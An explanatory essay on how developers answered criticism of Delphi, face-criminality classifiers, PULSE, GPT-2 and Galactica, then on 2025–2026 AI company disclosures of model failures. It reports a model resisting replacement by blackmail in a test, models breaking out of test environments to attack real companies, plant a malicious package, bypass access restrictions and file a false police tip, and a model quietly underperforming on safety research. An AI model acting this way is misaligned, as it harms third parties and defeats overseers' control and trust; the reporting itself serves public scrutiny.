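The team did test hostile questions separately, on a different system. For this it collected morally charged questions from the demo that Delphi found difficult, and asked five annotators to judge each one. It then built Delphi-Hybrid, which checks Delphi's verdict against other verdicts before answering. The system works in four steps:

1. It rewrites the question in several ways and splits it into parts, so that "mass genocide for greater good" also yields "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good".
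2. It collects Delphi's verdict on each version and part. It also applies ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", with the help of another model that infers what an action involves.
3. It links every pair of verdicts that contradict each other, and then searches for the best set of verdicts to keep.
4. It takes a majority vote among the verdicts that remain.

In the third step, the system maximises a score:

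score = total weight of the verdicts kept + number of contradictions removed

Verdicts on the whole question, or on a rewritten version of it, have a weight of 3, while verdicts on a part of it or from one of Gert's rules have a weight of 1. Dropping Delphi's verdict on the whole question therefore loses three points, and is worthwhile only if it removes more than three contradictions. In the genocide example, the final answer changed from neutral to negative.

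Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on the hostile questions and 2.0% less accurate on ordinary ones. That is a modest gain for a good deal of added complexity. The hostile questions were also ones that users had already asked, and people trying to defeat the new system would look for new ones. Still, unlike the human-rights test, the result is direct evidence on the failure that critics cared about most.

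### Can a moral verdict be only a description?

Zeerak Talat and colleagues made a more basic criticism, first in a response to the 2021 paper and then in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). Delphi's developers called it descriptive, meaning it reports what people think is right without claiming they are correct. Talat and colleagues replied that any system that issues moral judgements is normative, whatever its developers intend, because telling people that an action is wrong promotes and reinforces a standard of behaviour. They argued that work on machine ethics should instead focus on how people use technology, with transparency, democratic values and clear accountability.

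The team quotes the objection and answers it in section 9 of its 2022 paper, mainly by comparing Delphi to an opinion survey. A researcher who asks people about their morals and publishes the results has not endorsed their views, even though some readers may treat the majority opinion as a guide. On this view, Delphi summarises and extends crowdworkers' answers. The 2025 paper similarly presents the Norm Bank as a record of particular people's judgements, which the authors do not necessarily endorse.

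The comparison works for the dataset but less well for the demo. A survey might report that 70% of 1,000 American adults consider an action wrong. Readers can see who was asked, how many people answered and how far they disagreed. Delphi's answer was just "it's wrong", with no indication of whose view this was or how many people disagreed. Delphi also answered questions the crowdworkers had never seen, so its verdicts were predictions of what they would have said. Even if it had been as accurate on the public's questions as on its test data, about 72,000 of every million verdicts would have differed from the crowdworkers' labels.

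Better documentation could have closed part of this gap. The demo could have displayed "most of the American crowdworkers we learned from would probably call this wrong", perhaps with an estimate of how many would disagree. Each answer would then have read more like a survey result, and screenshots of it would have included the qualification. This would not fully satisfy Talat and colleagues, since people may still defer to a machine that reports the majority view. However, few people want to ban surveys, which have the same effect.

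The team's own methods suggest that Delphi is not purely descriptive. In the human-rights test, the researchers treated Delphi as wrong if it denied that a group had a right, even if the answer reflected what many people believe or how a government behaves. They then retrained it to give fewer such answers. This was sensible, but it meant using a moral standard to correct the description. Jiang and colleagues partly accept this. They write that complete neutrality may be impossible, but that their approach reduces the role of researchers' own values because it learns from many people's judgements.

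They also adopted a theory that allows such corrections. In 1951 the philosopher John Rawls proposed looking for patterns in the moral judgements of many people, and he later argued that principles of justice should correct those judgements where they are prejudiced. The 2025 paper presents Delphi as the first half of this method, and Delphi+ and Delphi-Hybrid as early attempts at the second. This is a better defence than the survey comparison, but it means the team can no longer claim that the whole project is only descriptive, because someone has to choose the principles. The team used Gert's and said that other sets of rules would also work, which leaves open who should decide.

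If morality differs from person to person, teaching it to a machine might seem pointless, a worry for which the 2025 paper cites Talat and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues reply that research in law, anthropology and psychology has found important similarities between societies' moral systems. This reply is reasonable for cases like murder, but it helps less with taxes or table manners, and the demo answered questions about those just as readily.

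The team's strongest argument for the project is that AI systems already make choices with moral consequences, whether or not anyone has taught them about morality. The team also offers some evidence that Delphi can help. For example, with only 100 training examples from each of two hate-speech datasets, Delphi outperformed the best alternative the team tested by 4.05% and 5.81%. Someone who thinks Delphi should never have existed has to explain why uses like this do more harm than good. But the argument supports using Delphi as a component inside other systems much more than it supports a website where anyone could ask for a moral verdict.

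### Foresight and the name

The philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan objected that the team could have known before the launch that a model trained in this way would fail as it did, and should not have needed the public to demonstrate it. They also criticised the name. People consulted the oracle at Delphi, the most famous in ancient Greece, for guidance from a god. Naming a system after it invites the kind of trust that the developers later told users not to place in the system.

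The 2025 paper gives the first point considerable support. Jiang and colleagues write that Rawls foresaw the risk of shared prejudice in judgements gathered from the public, and date the amended theory to 1971. They also cite *Moral Machines*, a book Allen wrote with Wendell Wallach, for the view that such a system needs both examples and rules. If the problem was already in the literature, the team could have described it in the first abstract and the first version of the demo.

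In the team's defence, they could know that Delphi would have biases without knowing which ones. The public's questions showed where it failed, and the team used 78,131 of them to improve it. A small group of testers might have taken a long time to think of as many. But a developer can collect hostile questions without opening a demo to everyone. OpenAI had set a precedent two years earlier by releasing GPT-2 in stages, and a few hundred invited users would probably have found the genocide problem quickly. Their questions would have been less varied, but the team could have corrected the worst failures before the demo had an audience of millions.

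Documentation could have answered the complaint about foresight if the team had published it at the start, but it can do little about the name. Calling the system Delphi undercuts any disclaimer telling users not to treat it as an oracle. The team could easily have changed the name before the launch. They kept it in both rewritten papers, but by then the criticism was attached to it, and a new name might have looked like an attempt to escape the record. Jiang and colleagues do now write that Delphi "certainly is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide" to everyday ethical decisions. They leave it to theorists and society at large to debate whether a better successor could advise people directly.

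### Who can obtain the model and data

The 2025 paper's abstract calls Delphi open-source, and its discussion describes the code, the models and the Norm Bank as publicly available. The data statement at the end of the methods section is more restrictive. Researchers must fill in a form about themselves to receive a download link, and they may use the data only for research. The form also helps the team track how people use the data.

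The code repository, last updated in February 2025, matches the stricter account and adds a condition. Jiang and colleagues link to the form for the data, but ask anyone who wants the trained model, or access to it through an interface, to email Liwei Jiang, the paper's first author.

| Item | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Code for training and testing | Download it freely |
| Norm Bank data | Complete a form and use the data for research only |
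| Trained Delphi models | Email the first author |

Delphi's code is open, but its weights are not, because a user needs a reply from one researcher to get them. The repository lists no criteria for granting or refusing a request, so an outside critic cannot tell in advance whether they would get a copy to test.

The arrangement is a fairly weak barrier to misuse. Anyone who obtains the data can use the published code to train their own version. Jiang and colleagues report that training took about 72 hours on a 32-core set of Google's specialised chips, which a company or a well-funded laboratory could afford. The email requirement is a bigger obstacle for a student or an independent auditor who wants to check the team's results but cannot afford to repeat the training.

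## How the authors of other criticised research models responded

Delphi's developers answered criticism by rewriting their paper, retraining the model and arguing back in print. Four other teams with well-known models responded differently. Two computer scientists defended their claim that software could recognise criminals by their faces, a university team added a model card, OpenAI released a language model in stages, and Meta closed a demo on its third day.

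### Criminality from faces

In November 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, posted a paper claiming that software could distinguish criminals from other people by their faces. They trained four classifiers on identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men, 730 of them in the criminal group. The most accurate classifier, a neural network, was right 89.5% of the time. Wu and Zhang argued that automation was a safeguard because a computer has no emotions or prejudices.

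Critics replied that if police and judges treat some faces as more suspicious, a classifier trained on convictions will learn their prejudices. The critics also thought that the set of photographs was too small, and that the classifiers might be detecting smiles or the white collars that only some of the men wore.

Wu and Zhang (2016) answered in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, an addendum they placed in front of the original paper. They conceded that it was "a serious oversight" to take court convictions at face value as ground truth (the labels a classifier learns to reproduce), and agreed that the paper needed a caveat about bias in the data. They apologised for not controlling for social class, which they could not do because the details were confidential, and guessed that controlling for it would have made their classifiers less accurate.

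They rejected most of the other criticisms. They had cropped the photographs to the face, which removed any collars. To check whether the classifiers were just memorising a small dataset, they had shuffled the labels and retrained the classifiers, which then did no better than chance. They also objected to accusations of racism, pointed out that they had never proposed that police use the method, and said they strongly opposed any practical use of it.

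To support this, they calculated how likely a man flagged by the neural network was to be a criminal. They took China's crime rate as 0.36%, so 10,000 men would include 36 criminals. The network would flag 89% of the criminals, or 32 men, and 7% of the other 9,964, or about 697 men. Only 32 of the 729 flagged men, or 4.4%, would be criminals.

The arithmetic is correct and is a good reason not to use the classifier. But it assumes that the network works as well on the public as it did on the photographs, which critics doubted. On that assumption, a flagged man would still be 12 times as likely as the average man to be an offender, which would be a remarkable thing to learn from a face. The addendum therefore limits how people should use the result but leaves the result itself unchanged.

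Four years later Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) challenged the result itself in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*. They imagine five photographs of one person, taken before any thought of crime, while planning one, after committing it, in prison and after release. A developer has to decide which to label "criminal". Every answer implies either that some people are born criminal and look it, or that planning a crime, committing it or being convicted changes a person's face.

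They also found a serious flaw in the data. Wu and Zhang had collected the non-criminal photographs from the internet and the criminal ones from police sources. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as how the files were processed, would let a classifier separate the two groups without learning anything about faces. Shuffling the labels cannot detect this problem, because it also breaks the link between label and source. The labels were also weaker than Wu and Zhang admitted in their addendum. Police had publicly listed 330 of the 730 men in the criminal group as wanted suspects, so nearly half the group was labelled criminal on suspicion, without a verdict.

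Bowyer and colleagues then showed how easily such an error can arise. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish American police mugshots from photographs in a separate public collection, and it was right 95.9% of the time. When they tested it on 689 photographs from a third collection, of people who had probably never been convicted of anything, it labelled 63% of them criminal.

This experiment did not use Wu and Zhang's photographs, so it shows only that their result could have arisen in the same way. It more closely reproduces a 2020 study by Hashemi and Hall, which reported 97% accuracy using mugshots from the same American database. Hashemi and Hall noted in their paper that the two groups of photographs came from different sources, but thought this might have helped the classifier only slightly. The difference in sources invalidated their result. They later agreed with the journal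 to retract the paper.

Bowyer and colleagues suggest that reviewers reject any paper of this kind in which each label comes from a separate source. This rule is more useful than a caveat because a reviewer can apply it before publication without judging the authors' motives.

### PULSE

PULSE, a method that researchers at Duke University published in 2020, turns a blurred picture of a face into a sharp one. It relies on StyleGAN, a program from the chip company NVIDIA that generates realistic faces of people who do not exist. As Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) explain in *PULSE*, the method works by searching:

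1. It starts with a random face from StyleGAN.
2. It shrinks that face to the size of the blurred picture and measures the difference between the two.
3. It adjusts the face to reduce the difference, and repeats this 100 times.

PULSE searches for a setting *z* of the generator *G* that makes shrink(*G*(*z*)) as close as possible to the blurred picture. At its most extreme, it turns a picture of 16 × 16 pixels into one of 1,024 × 1,024, so each original pixel becomes 4,096 new ones and almost all of the detail is invented.

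People who tried the published code soon found that it tended to generate white faces. In the best-known example, it turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into an image of a white man.

Menon and colleagues revised the paper, adding a section on bias and a model card in the format that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed. The card describes the face version of PULSE as purely an art project and rules out using it to identify anyone. It explains that many different faces shrink to the same blurred picture, so nobody can work out which one was the original. Retraining the generator could not remove the need for this warning, even if it eliminated the racial bias.

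The card was less successful at measuring the bias. The original test used photographs of celebrities, almost 90% of them white, and PULSE had always found a match. Menon and colleagues therefore ran a new test on FairFace, a collection with a more even mix of races. PULSE succeeded for 79.2% of Black faces, 83.4% of white faces and between 87.0% and 90.2% of faces in five other groups.

However, PULSE was counted as successful whenever it found a face that matched the picture when shrunk, even if it had turned a Black woman into a white woman. White people had the second-lowest score of the seven groups, so a reader who saw only these figures might conclude that PULSE worked badly for white people. Menon and colleagues acknowledged that the measure was lacking because it did not reflect how varied the faces were. Their card shows that a developer can follow the format by reporting results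 for each group and still miss the fault that people complained about.

They also looked for the cause of the bias. Widening or narrowing the search made no apparent difference, and neither did starting from many more random faces. They concluded that PULSE had probably inherited the bias from StyleGAN, and cited a study in which 72.6% of the people in StyleGAN's pictures were white. They did not replace StyleGAN, though they expected better generators to be easy to substitute.

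Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*. They trained PULSE and four other methods twice, once on a balanced set of faces and once on a set that was more than 80% white. They then sharpened 1,400 blurred faces, 200 from each of seven racial groups, and used software to judge whether the person's race in each new picture matched their race in the original.

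| Method | Wrong race after training on mostly white faces | Wrong race after training on balanced faces |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% | 59% |
| DDRM, a newer method | 68% | 36% |

Balanced data nearly halved DDRM's errors but barely helped PULSE. In another test, Laszkiewicz and colleagues used pictures so blurred that they contained no information about race. PULSE turned nearly all of these pictures into white faces when it was trained on mostly white faces. After training on balanced data, it produced no white faces, and the software classified almost all the faces it generated as Southeast Asian or Latino.

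The explanation in the revised paper was therefore incomplete. Skewed training data matters, but PULSE's search method also seems to favour a few kinds of face. The later test has weaknesses too, since it used smaller pictures and the software that classified race is only about 71% accurate on FairFace. Laszkiewicz and colleagues reduced the effect of classification errors by choosing test photographs that the software had labelled correctly. None of the five methods passed the researchers' statistical tests for fairness.

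### GPT-2

OpenAI's critics, by contrast, complained that it had published too little. GPT-2 generated text by repeatedly predicting the next word, and its paragraphs were more coherent than those of earlier models. In February 2019 OpenAI published the smallest of four versions and withheld the larger ones, the training data and the training code. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automatically produce abuse and spam. It called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

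Other groups soon built similar models. The table measures size in parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

| 2019 | What OpenAI released | What others released |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million | Smaller versions of Grover, a model trained to write fake news, with its training code |
| August | 774 million | A copy of the largest GPT-2, by two graduate students at Brown University |
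| September | | A 1.6-billion-parameter model from the software company Salesforce, and the largest Grover |
| November | 1.5 billion, the full model | |

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers and records several objections to OpenAI's decision. Some researchers saw nothing special in GPT-2. One joked that it had become dangerous by improving on the previous record for predicting Wikipedia text by 0.8 points. Others suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity, since calling a model dangerous implies that it is powerful. A professor at New York University expected that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the model within a month or two. Rowan Zellers, who led the work on Grover, thought that withholding such models was the biggest danger, because researchers could not build defences against models they could not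 study.

These objections partly conflict. If GPT-2 was an ordinary model, researchers had little need for it to prepare defences. Zellers's objection was the most constructive, because OpenAI could address it without publishing everything.

In May, OpenAI named its approach "staged release" and began sharing the larger versions of GPT-2 with selected partners. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) lists four partners, all of them universities or university research centres, and reports that each agreement took extensive negotiation. Zellers was quicker and less careful. When researchers emailed him, he looked up their names online and then gave them the largest version of Grover.

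The plan could work only if others who could build such a model also held back, and OpenAI had no authority over them. In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had copied GPT-2 and planned to publish the copy. Google had lent him computing power that he valued at about $43,000. A call with OpenAI staff about possible misuse did not fully persuade him to stop. He changed his mind after talking to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make very advanced AI safe. The researcher thought that GPT-2 itself would do little harm but that laboratories would eventually need to be able to delay a dangerous release without others mocking or undercutting them. Leahy's copy turned out to be much weaker than the original.

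The students at Brown did publish theirs, partly to show how easy it was. They too had used free computing power from Google, which, according to Shevlane, stood to gain if researchers trained large models on its chips. Companies were more cooperative. The AI firms Hugging Face and AI21 Labs explicitly followed OpenAI's timetable, and NVIDIA published the code for a larger model without the model itself. Shevlane suggests that companies found this easier than universities did because their managers can block a publication and their public-relations staff worry about the reaction.

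When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported these findings:

- Readers surveyed by Cornell University rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the version released in August.
- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies.
- OpenAI's own software recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which it considered too low to rely on alone. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.
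- OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Only the survey and the lack of known misuse favoured release. OpenAI also acknowledged that determined people could copy a model whether or not it published its own, and a senior employee told Shevlane that the existing copies had contributed to the decision.

The lack of known misuse does not show who was right in February, because the danger may have been small all along, the delay may have helped, or OpenAI may have missed some misuse. Solaiman and colleagues mainly monitored public forums and admit that governments and sophisticated criminal groups are much harder to observe. Shevlane judges the staged release a partial success and estimates that it took about four to seven months before a malicious person could have downloaded something similar to the full model.

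The same senior employee said that OpenAI's decision was also partly symbolic, and meant to start changing how researchers publish before the change became urgent. The misuse figures cannot measure success at that aim, for which the cooperation of several companies matters more than whether anyone used GPT-2 for spam.

Later writers kept the idea of staged release but wanted outsiders to have more control over it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends that independent auditors examine models during a staged release. It also suggests that a neutral board choose who gets early access, because auditors might otherwise keep quiet about bad results for fear of losing theirs. A model can also leak before the stages are complete. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked the image generator Stable Diffusion 12 days after its developers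 first offered it through a hosted service.

### Galactica

On 15 November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a set of six language models for scientific work, with a public demo. Silicon UK reported that users could ask it for an encyclopedia entry, a literature review or a research paper on nearly any subject. The demo carried a warning that Galactica could invent things. Ross Taylor, one of Galactica's developers, later recalled that the demo had four disclaimers (quoted in Willison, 2023).

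Scientists quickly found serious errors in Galactica's output. Vice reported on posts by the computer scientist Michael Black, which showed that Galactica wrote confidently worded articles with no research behind them. Some of its citations attributed nonexistent papers to real scientists. Another computer scientist, Willie Agnew, noticed that Galactica returned nothing for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS", probably because of an automatic filter. According to The Conversation, other critics reported that it produced hate speech. Meta had apparently blocked some sensitive subjects, including legitimate areas of research, but had no effective way to prevent false science.

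Meta's promotion of Galactica also contradicted its disclaimers and gave users who believed it little reason to check the model's references. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as promising that Galactica would turn a typed request into a paper "with relevant references, formulas, and everything".

Meta closed the demo on Thursday 17 November, although researchers could still download the models. In *Galactica's dis-assemblage*, Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon (2025) attribute the closure to the models' strong tendency to invent things or to their disappointing performance.

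Two people at Meta later gave different explanations of what had gone wrong. Joelle Pineau, a head of AI research there, told VentureBeat that Galactica was a research project and that the public had mistaken it for a product. She said it invented things less often than other models because it had learned from scientific text. She also said that Meta took down the demo so that people would not be misled, and that it had since learned to publish a guide to responsible use with its models.

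Taylor was harder on the team. He said it had only eight people, who were overworked and released a demo "without checks". The demo used a base model, one trained only to predict text. The team had known what critics might say but lost sight of it under the workload. They had hoped to learn what scientists would ask such a model, so that they could train it on those questions. Journalists instead asked about subjects it was not meant for, which Taylor said the team should have foreseen.

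Taylor's account is more useful to other developers because it includes a step the team could have taken before the launch. Pineau may well be right that Galactica invented less than other models, but that hardly helps a scientist whose name appears on an invented paper. A guide probably wouldn't have helped much either, since the demo already had four warnings about this problem. People could also share Galactica's text without the warnings, as they could with Delphi's verdicts.

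Invented references alone do not explain why Meta closed the Galactica demo, since ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched about two weeks later, also produced them and stayed open. Pineau said that people in 2022 were surprised by fabrications that would hardly have been news a year later. Users may also have expected more accuracy from Galactica than from a general chatbot because Meta had promised that it could produce scientific papers.

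### How the responses compare

The table sorts the responses into six kinds. Defending means arguing that the criticism is wrong, and clarifying means restating what a model is or what it is for. Correcting means changing the model or its code, and withdrawing means taking down the model, demo or paper. A dash means the sources describe no such response.

| Model | Defended | Clarified | Documented | Restricted | Corrected | Withdrew |
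|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Compared it to an opinion survey | A research prototype, not advice | Rewrote the paper | Terms of use, forms for access | Patched and retrained it | – |
| Criminality classifiers | Rejected the charges of racism and memorising | Not for practical use | Admitted weak labels and no control for class | – | – | – |
| PULSE | – | An art project, not for identification | Model card and section on bias | – | Apparently fixed a fault in the code, but not the bias | – |
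| GPT-2 | Kept to its plan | Named the plan "staged release" | Model card and reports on misuse | Withheld larger versions, then released them | – | – |
| Galactica | Said it invented less than other models | A research project, not a product | Admitted the lack of checks a year later | – | – | Closed the demo |

All five groups clarified what they had made and provided some documentation. Both steps take little effort, and neither requires researchers to give up a result or a model. Only Delphi's developers reported retraining their model to reduce the fault that critics had found. Menon and colleagues would have needed a different face generator, and perhaps a different search method, to reduce the fault in theirs. If Bowyer and colleagues are right, Wu and Zhang could not have corrected their classifiers by retraining them, because there is no true label for a classifier to learn.

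The cases also give some evidence about which responses critics accept. Wu and Zhang's warning against practical use did not satisfy Bowyer and colleagues, who thought the finding was false. Retraction, which Hashemi and Hall eventually agreed to, is the fitting response to a false finding. Zellers wanted researchers to have access to GPT-2, which a better description of its dangers would not have provided. Leahy was under no obligation to OpenAI, but he gave up his plan to publish after hearing a reason he found convincing. Menon and colleagues' account of the bias did not end the criticism, but it gave Laszkiewicz and colleagues a specific explanation to test. Each critic wanted something different, so a developer has to work out whether the complaint is about a claim, a missing fact, a fault or a lack of access before choosing how to respond.

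Five famous controversies cannot show how common each response is. Developers who correct a fault as soon as someone reports it seldom make the news, while those who argue with their critics often do. Suppose that users report faults in 1,000 models, and that 800 developers correct them and 200 defend them. If journalists cover 2% of the corrections and 30% of the defences, the public hears about 16 corrections and 60 defences, so defences make up 79% of the known cases but only 20% of all cases. Quiet withdrawals may also be undercounted, because they may leave little for anyone to study. To find out what developers usually do, a researcher would have to start from a complete list of models or fault reports and follow up every one.

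## What AI companies have disclosed about their models' failures

Companies that sell access to their models usually document them on a regular schedule, which few research teams do. In 2025, critics complained mainly that these documents were late or missing. By 2026, companies were voluntarily publishing accounts of their models' misbehaviour, and debate had shifted to what those accounts left out and who would read them.

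### Late and missing documents in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It said the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. The card appeared on 16 April, and critics said it lacked detail, particularly on tests for dangerous capabilities. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the safety commitments it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping them.

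OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and told TechCrunch that it would not write a system card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". A month later it opened a web page of safety test results that included results for GPT-4.1. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 on 9 July, also without a system card. Safety researchers at two competitors, Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic, publicly criticised xAI. The company published a system card for Grok 4 on 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

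Google and OpenAI both relied on labels they had given their own products. The label "experimental" did not help the people already using Gemini 2.5 Pro during those 22 days. OpenAI had a better case, since a model needs less testing for catastrophic abilities when a stronger one has already gone through the same tests. But this justifies leaving out only one part of a system card. A business choosing GPT-4.1 still needed to know how often it made things up.

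All these companies now publish cards with their major models. Google also publishes separate reports on the most severe risks, and OpenAI keeps its documents on a dedicated safety site. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release and a risk report every three to six months. In 2026 it also began publishing more frequent reports on particular kinds of behaviour.

### The blackmail test

The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, was Anthropic's first to include a detailed assessment of misalignment. A model is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developer did not intend. In one test, Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional company and had access to the company's emails. The emails indicated that the company was about to replace it with another model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude often threatened to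 reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead, and did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new model as more capable and similar in its values.

Anthropic designed the scenario to leave Claude little choice but to resort to blackmail or accept being replaced. When Claude had more options, it tended to prefer milder ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. The test shows that Claude could choose blackmail under pressure, but not how often it would do so in a real office.

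A month later Anthropic published a follow-up study of 16 models from several developers. In one version of the scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. The Jerusalem Post later made the more alarming claim that this was misconduct in as many as 96% of tested scenarios. The figure is the share of repeated runs of a single scenario, which researchers had built to bring out bad behaviour.

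Some people dismissed reports like these as alarmism, or as marketing to make a model sound powerful. OpenAI had faced the same suspicion over GPT-2. Frightening stories may also help a company get regulation that its competitors would find harder to meet. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a regulatory strategy "based on fear-mongering", though he was objecting to its warnings in general, not to this test.

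Nobody outside Anthropic can settle its motives, but some of the evidence fits the marketing theory badly. The blackmail passage takes up less than a page of a document more than 120 pages long. The follow-up study found similar behaviour in competitors' models, so it gave customers no reason to think Claude unusually powerful. Anthropic also published the code for that study, so sceptics could change the scenario and check whether the result held. The complaint of alarmism is fairer when applied to some of the press coverage, which left out how little choice the model had.

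Anthropic has since explained that it publishes test cases of this kind because examples of a model altering records or hiding a change to code help developers measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. By this reasoning, a disclosure should be judged by whether someone uses it to improve the next model.

According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company traced the behaviour to online text in the training data that portrays AI as evil and intent on its own survival, and claimed to have removed the behaviour completely from newer models. On its research blog, Anthropic more cautiously reports "substantial progress" on the original blackmail tests. This wording is easier to defend because a model that passes a well-known test may still misbehave in a situation that nobody has written down. The blog also describes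 newer failures, including a model that mislabelled a transcript and one that coached a person acting on its behalf.

### Break-ins and a false tip to the police

The blackmail test involved a fictional company and a fictional engineer, but in 2026 several AI companies had to report what their models had done to real organisations.

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar and found three incidents, which it described on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three took place during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a computer to find a hidden piece of text. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have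 access because of a misconfiguration at Irregular, an outside testing firm.

- Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It took passwords and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a booby-trapped software package to PyPI, a public library of Python code. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose passwords Claude then used to go further into its network.
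- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic found the three incidents on 24 July and on 27 July notified two of the three organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusions. It had not yet managed to reach the third. The company disclosed the incidents quickly once it had found them, but it was much slower to detect them. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic went looking only after OpenAI's announcement.

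The July report also concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. This was convenient, since a company can correct a network setting far more easily than a model's tendencies. Six weeks later, Anthropic published a follow-up that partly withdrew this conclusion. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic now called Claude's actions "misaligned", though within a narrow scope, and thought them unlikely in ordinary use. It released the transcript so that others could repeat the analysis.

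Anthropic had good reason to publish before it understood everything, because the affected companies needed to know. But someone who read only the July report would have seen only the milder explanation. An early account is more useful if it separates what happened from why it happened, because the explanation is much more likely to change later.

The next report concerned less serious behaviour and caused more public anger. In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), dated 9 October, the company described four kinds of action:

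- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company described the real-world effects as minimal and attributed most of the cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. It said it was changing its training to make this less likely, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

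The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form indicating it might have information about one of them. The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to detectives.

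The police first heard about the event on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after it happened and two days before Anthropic published. In *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, Landymore (2026) emphasised the delay, and The Business Times reported that the police called it "unacceptable". In their statement, the police also reminded technology companies that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

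Anthropic assessed the harm, which was small, while the police objected to the conduct. The harm was small largely because of a spam filter on the police site, for which Anthropic deserves no credit. The July search probably wouldn't have found the tip either, since it covered cybersecurity tests and the tip came from an exercise in using websites. The 81 days include both the time Anthropic needed to discover the tip and the time it then took to tell the police, and only the second period involved a decision about disclosure. A company that publishes incidents like this could give the dates of discovery and notification so that the people affected can see which part was slow.

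Anthropic also withheld the organisations' names and some details, at the organisations' request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check whether "minimal" is accurate. They could check in the Philadelphia case because the police gave their own account.

Suspending internet access was the strongest part of the response because it protects strangers whether or not the retraining works. But it also makes tests less realistic, a tradeoff Anthropic had acknowledged in July when it wrote that developers must weigh the realism of live internet access in tests against the risk. A model that behaves well offline may still misbehave once customers connect it to the web.

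OpenAI has also continued to disclose its models' failures. In November, for example, it reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

In all these reports the company investigated itself. Outsiders had more of a role in examining Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. In the 186-page report, the company argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written the next day from a cybersecurity point of view, highlights Anthropic's admissions that it had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and had discovered an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic revised an earlier risk rating because of the gap.

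Another commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, covers further disclosures, including that Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and had left some unrestricted agents unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. It credits Anthropic for volunteering alarming details. Few of these facts make the company look good, which is some evidence against the view that it publishes only what helps it.

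Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities and that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm. It thinks a model is very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all its behaviour, but if one did, it thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model knew it was a test.

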